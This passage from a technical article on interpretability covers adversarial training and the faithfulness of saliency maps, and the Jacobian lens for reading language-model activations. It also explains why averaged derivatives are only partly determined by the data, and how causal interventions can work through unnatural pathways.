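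Faithfulness needs a different test, so the researchers removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and scored the map by how far accuracy fell. A higher score means a more faithful map. The table lists the plain gradient's scores for the ordinary model, the adversarially trained model, and the model adversarially trained with smoothing, in that order.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Faithfulness |
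|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% | 9.5%, 67.7%, 66.8% | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% | 4.8%, 54.3%, 53.9% | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| Imagenette | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% | 1.6%, 12.2%, 13.5% | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps look much better but hardly changed their faithfulness. Smoothing helped noticeably only on Imagenette. The Imagenette networks are unusual, because they lost over a quarter of their accuracy when trained against attacks of just 1/255 and still resisted few of those attacks.

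*Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of models for vehicles, found a larger difference. When the researchers removed the pixels with the largest gradients, the accuracy of an ordinary network hardly fell, while that of an adversarially trained one fell sharply. Some of the adversarially trained network's maps were still noisy, so faithfulness did not guarantee clarity in this study either. A steeper fall does not necessarily show that a map is more faithful, because the network may simply cope badly with missing pixels. Comparing each network's map with a random ranking of pixels for the same network would help to distinguish these explanations.

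### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training can't distinguish an off-manifold artefact from a faint pattern that predicts the label, because it penalises steep gradients along both. It therefore makes the model rely less on both, though only the loss of the pattern lowers accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this cost can be unavoidable. In their example, one feature equals the label, 1 or −1, in 95% of cases. Each of $d$ other features has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only $\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each faint feature is nearly useless alone, but their average classifies more than 99% of cases correctly. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 shifts every faint feature to its average for the wrong class. Any classifier with an accuracy of $1 - \delta$ therefore has an accuracy under attack of at most

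$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \, \delta = 19\,\delta$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, and its map has a single bright entry. That map is clearer because the model ignores useful information. It accurately explains the robust model but would be a poor explanation of the more accurate one.

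The data in this example vary in every direction, so undetermined components can't be the cause of the trade-off. The trade-off also doesn't always occur. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many.

Robust training also takes more computation, about $K$ times as much when each attack has $K$ steps, according to Johnson and Rim (2026) in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. Their method instead penalises the network's response along a few sensitive directions, calculated from its weights and active neurons. On MNIST, training with 40-step attacks took 8.7 times as much computation as this method, which gave similar robustness to perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's length but less robustness to larger ones.

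## Gradient-based readings of language-model activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Real text produces activations that fill only a small part of the space of possible activations, so they can be treated as a manifold. Interpretability researchers differentiate a model's output with respect to these activations to find out what the model is computing. The data only partly determine these derivatives, just as they only partly determine derivatives with respect to an image's pixels.

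### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into words. Let $h$ be the activation of one token in a middle layer, and $h'$ the last-layer activation of the same token or a later one. The Jacobian $J_h = \partial h' / \partial h$ is a matrix that describes how a small change in $h$ changes $h'$. For each layer, the lens averages this matrix over token positions and 1,000 passages of text:

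$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h'}{\partial h}\right]$$

The product $Jh$ estimates what the activation $h$ will contribute to the last layer. The model's final step converts last-layer activations into a score for every token, so applying it to $Jh$ gives a ranked list of tokens.

A Jacobian from a single passage mixes what the activation generally disposes the model to output with how the model uses it in that passage. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across passages to isolate the general disposition. When the answer to a question was the colour of Mars, the resulting lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. Swapping the lens's directions for soccer and rugby made the model answer "rugby".

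Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the averaging adds noise, the concept has no single-token name, or they failed to recognise real content. They consider the lens useful but not sufficient for monitoring a model's reasoning. Part of the noise evidently comes from the raw derivative. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant with different rules for passing derivatives backwards through the network, which made early-layer readouts clearer in most of the models tested. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 instead of layer 20.

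### What the model's outputs leave open

Mackey and colleagues split the average derivative into a tangent and a normal part. If $P_h$ is the projection onto the tangent directions at $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_h] = \mathbb{E}[J_h P_h] + \mathbb{E}[J_h (I - P_h)]$$

The later layers' behavior on real activations determines the first term, the tangent part. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions. For example, the activation for "Paris" might combine the directions for France, capital cities and art. The tangent directions at an activation are then the directions of the concepts active there. Under some further assumptions, the tangent part assigns each concept a weighted average of the output with the concept present minus the output with it removed.

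The second term, the average normal part, is not determined by the map's outputs on real activations. Their Theorem 3 extends Anders and colleagues' result about input gradients to averages. For any smooth map from the middle layer to the last, there is another smooth map that gives the same output for every real activation but has a different average normal part. The two averages can differ by any matrix that maps to zero every direction that is tangent at almost every activation. If there are no such directions, they can differ by any matrix.

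The function $x_1$ on the unit circle shows that averaging gives no general protection. Its average derivative is $(1, 0)$. Adding a multiple of $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ changes the derivative at every point of the circle, but these changes point outwards all the way round, so they average to zero. A different addition survives the averaging:

$$\tilde f(x) = x_1 + (x_2 - x_1)\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1\right)$$

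This function also equals $x_1$ everywhere on the circle, but its average derivative is $(0, 1)$. A lens built from it would read out $x_2$, not $x_1$. Mackey and colleagues confirmed in a small language model that a readout can change drastically while the model's outputs stay almost the same.

The theorem requires the activations to lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the opposite case, in which activations fill the whole space with a smooth density $p$. For a function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts then gives

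$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(h)\, \nabla \log p(h)^{\top}\right]$$

The right-hand side contains only the outputs and the density, so the outputs would completely determine the average derivative. Real activations probably fall between the two cases. If they typically lie a small distance $s$ from the surface, changing a slope perpendicular to the surface by $a$ changes the output by about $as$, so a large change to the lens may change the outputs somewhat.

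### Projecting the activation

Mackey and colleagues expected the tangent part to contain most of the readable content. They tested this on three open models with six sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues. Each prompt should lead the model to represent a known word that is neither in the text nor the next token. The score is the word's rank in the readout, where 1 is best. They estimated the tangent directions by calculating how differences between neighbouring token vectors at the model's input carry through to the layer of interest.

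They first projected each activation and applied the ordinary lens to the result. The table shows the median rank, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

The tangent part alone gave a better average rank than the whole activation in all three models. However, these averages are dominated by one of the six sets, whose target words are unstated themes, such as the emotion a passage evokes, and rank far worse than the others. Without that set, using only the tangent part improves the average from 23 to 9 for Qwen but worsens it from 9 to 14 for OLMo and from 6 to 9 for LLaMA. The gain is clear only for Qwen, and for the other two models it depends on the task.

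Projection hurt OLMo and LLaMA on arithmetic, among other tasks. Earlier work found that models represent some quantities on curved structures such as circles. If a circle is centered at zero, the vector to any point on it is perpendicular to the tangent at that point, so projecting onto the tangent removes it. For OLMo, the normal part, which is the part that projection removes, did better on arithmetic than the whole activation (median rank 3 versus 7).

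### Projecting the derivative

Next, Mackey and colleagues projected the derivatives before averaging them, which gives a lens made only of the tangent part or only of the normal part. The ranks below are medians over all the prompts pooled, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Model | Full lens | Tangent lens | Normal lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 24 | 84 | 46 |
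| OLMo-2 7B | 14 | 125 | 13 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 5 | 34 | 6 |

The tangent lens did much worse than the full lens, while the normal lens did about as well as the full lens for OLMo and LLaMA. For misspelled words in OLMo, the median rank of the correct spelling was 3 with the full lens, 964 with the tangent lens and 2 with the normal lens. These results suggest that the normal part is not random, since a random part would give meaningless readouts.

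Their explanation is that tangent contributions cancel in the average. They measure this by the coherence of a matrix $M$ that varies from one activation to the next:

$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[M]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|M\|^2}$$

Here $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The coherence is 1 if the matrix is the same everywhere and close to 0 if the contributions cancel. The last column of the table is the coherence of the tangent part divided by that of the full derivative.

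| Model | Layer | Share of directions that are tangent | Relative coherence of the tangent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 4 | 17% | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 24 | 9% | 0.13 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4 | 10% | 0.59 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28 | 3% | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 4 | 13% | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 | 8% | 0.13 |

The relative coherence would equal the share in the third column if the tangent directions pointed every way equally often, regardless of the derivative. Qwen and LLaMA come close to that share in their later layers, where the lens reads most of the target words. OLMo stays far above it, yet its tangent lens lost the most, so cancellation can't fully explain that loss. Mackey and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the tangent directions is poor for OLMo.

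The linear representation hypothesis suggests why projecting the activation and projecting the derivative have such different effects. Suppose the derivative is the same everywhere and "Mars" is active in 1% of activations. The "Mars" direction is then tangent in only that 1%, so the average tangent part keeps 1% of the direction's effect and the average normal part keeps the other 99%. For a concept active in half of all activations, the tangent part keeps half of the effect. Compared with the full lens, the tangent lens would therefore favour the common concept over "Mars" by 50 to 1. Projecting a single activation avoids this distortion because it keeps every concept active in that activation at full strength.

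This would also fit the more general account in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that the lens's response to a direction is the product of three factors: the average size of the effect, its consistency across later tokens and its consistency across contexts. Projecting the derivative lowers the consistency across contexts, because the projection keeps a direction in some contexts and removes it in others.

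More data should reduce sampling error in the tangent lens but would not restore rare concepts. A larger corpus noticeably improved the lens for Qwen, and for OLMo on some tasks, so sampling error may explain part of the deficit.

### The contrast with images

Anders and colleagues found that saliency maps of images resisted manipulation after projection. Mackey and colleagues suggest that their results differ because the earlier work projected onto the manifold of input images. Their own tests used intermediate activations, where coherence is lost mainly in the later layers.

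Another difference is that a saliency map uses the gradient at one image rather than an average, so no other contributions can cancel it. Mackey and colleagues also tried the derivative at each individual activation in place of the average. The tangent part then did better than the normal part in all three models, with average ranks of 616 against 2,970 for Qwen, 590 against 871 for OLMo and 369 against 572 for LLaMA, though the unprojected derivative still did best. Averaging therefore seems to reverse the order of the two parts.

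Tangent projection can also help when editing one activation at a time. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) removes a concept such as gender from activations by following the gradient of a classifier that detects it, projecting each step onto tangent directions estimated from neighbouring natural activations. In tests on language and image models, versions of this method removed the concept with less damage to other information than unprojected steps did.

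### Undetermined does not mean random

We cannot predict which function training will produce just from knowing that many functions fit the data. Mackey and colleagues attribute the useful content of the normal part to three constraints: the network's limited capacity, the explicit penalties in training and the tendency of training to find simple functions.

In the flat data that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied, a direction that is normal at one input is normal at every input, so training leaves the weights in that direction at their random starting values. Activations are different if the set of active concepts changes with the text. For example, the direction for "Mars" is normal in a recipe but tangent in a passage about planets. Training on the passage about planets adjusts weights that the model also uses for the recipe, so the derivative in the recipe can carry information about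 "Mars" even though no recipe in the data mentions it.

This makes the normal part useful for ordinary models, but not a guarantee. Researchers face the same uncertainty when they replace or shift activations to test their effects, as in the soccer and rugby test. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods of this kind produce activations unlike natural ones. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text, which then produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

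In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Some of the interventions they tried use optimisation to find the direction that best changes an answer. On a gendered-pronoun task, when the added pathways were of the kinds easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes depended mainly on them.

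In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% when Liu and Chen barred the optimiser from the directions that the model normally uses for subject–verb agreement. These figures could be too low, because the check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its natural range but the combination is unusual.
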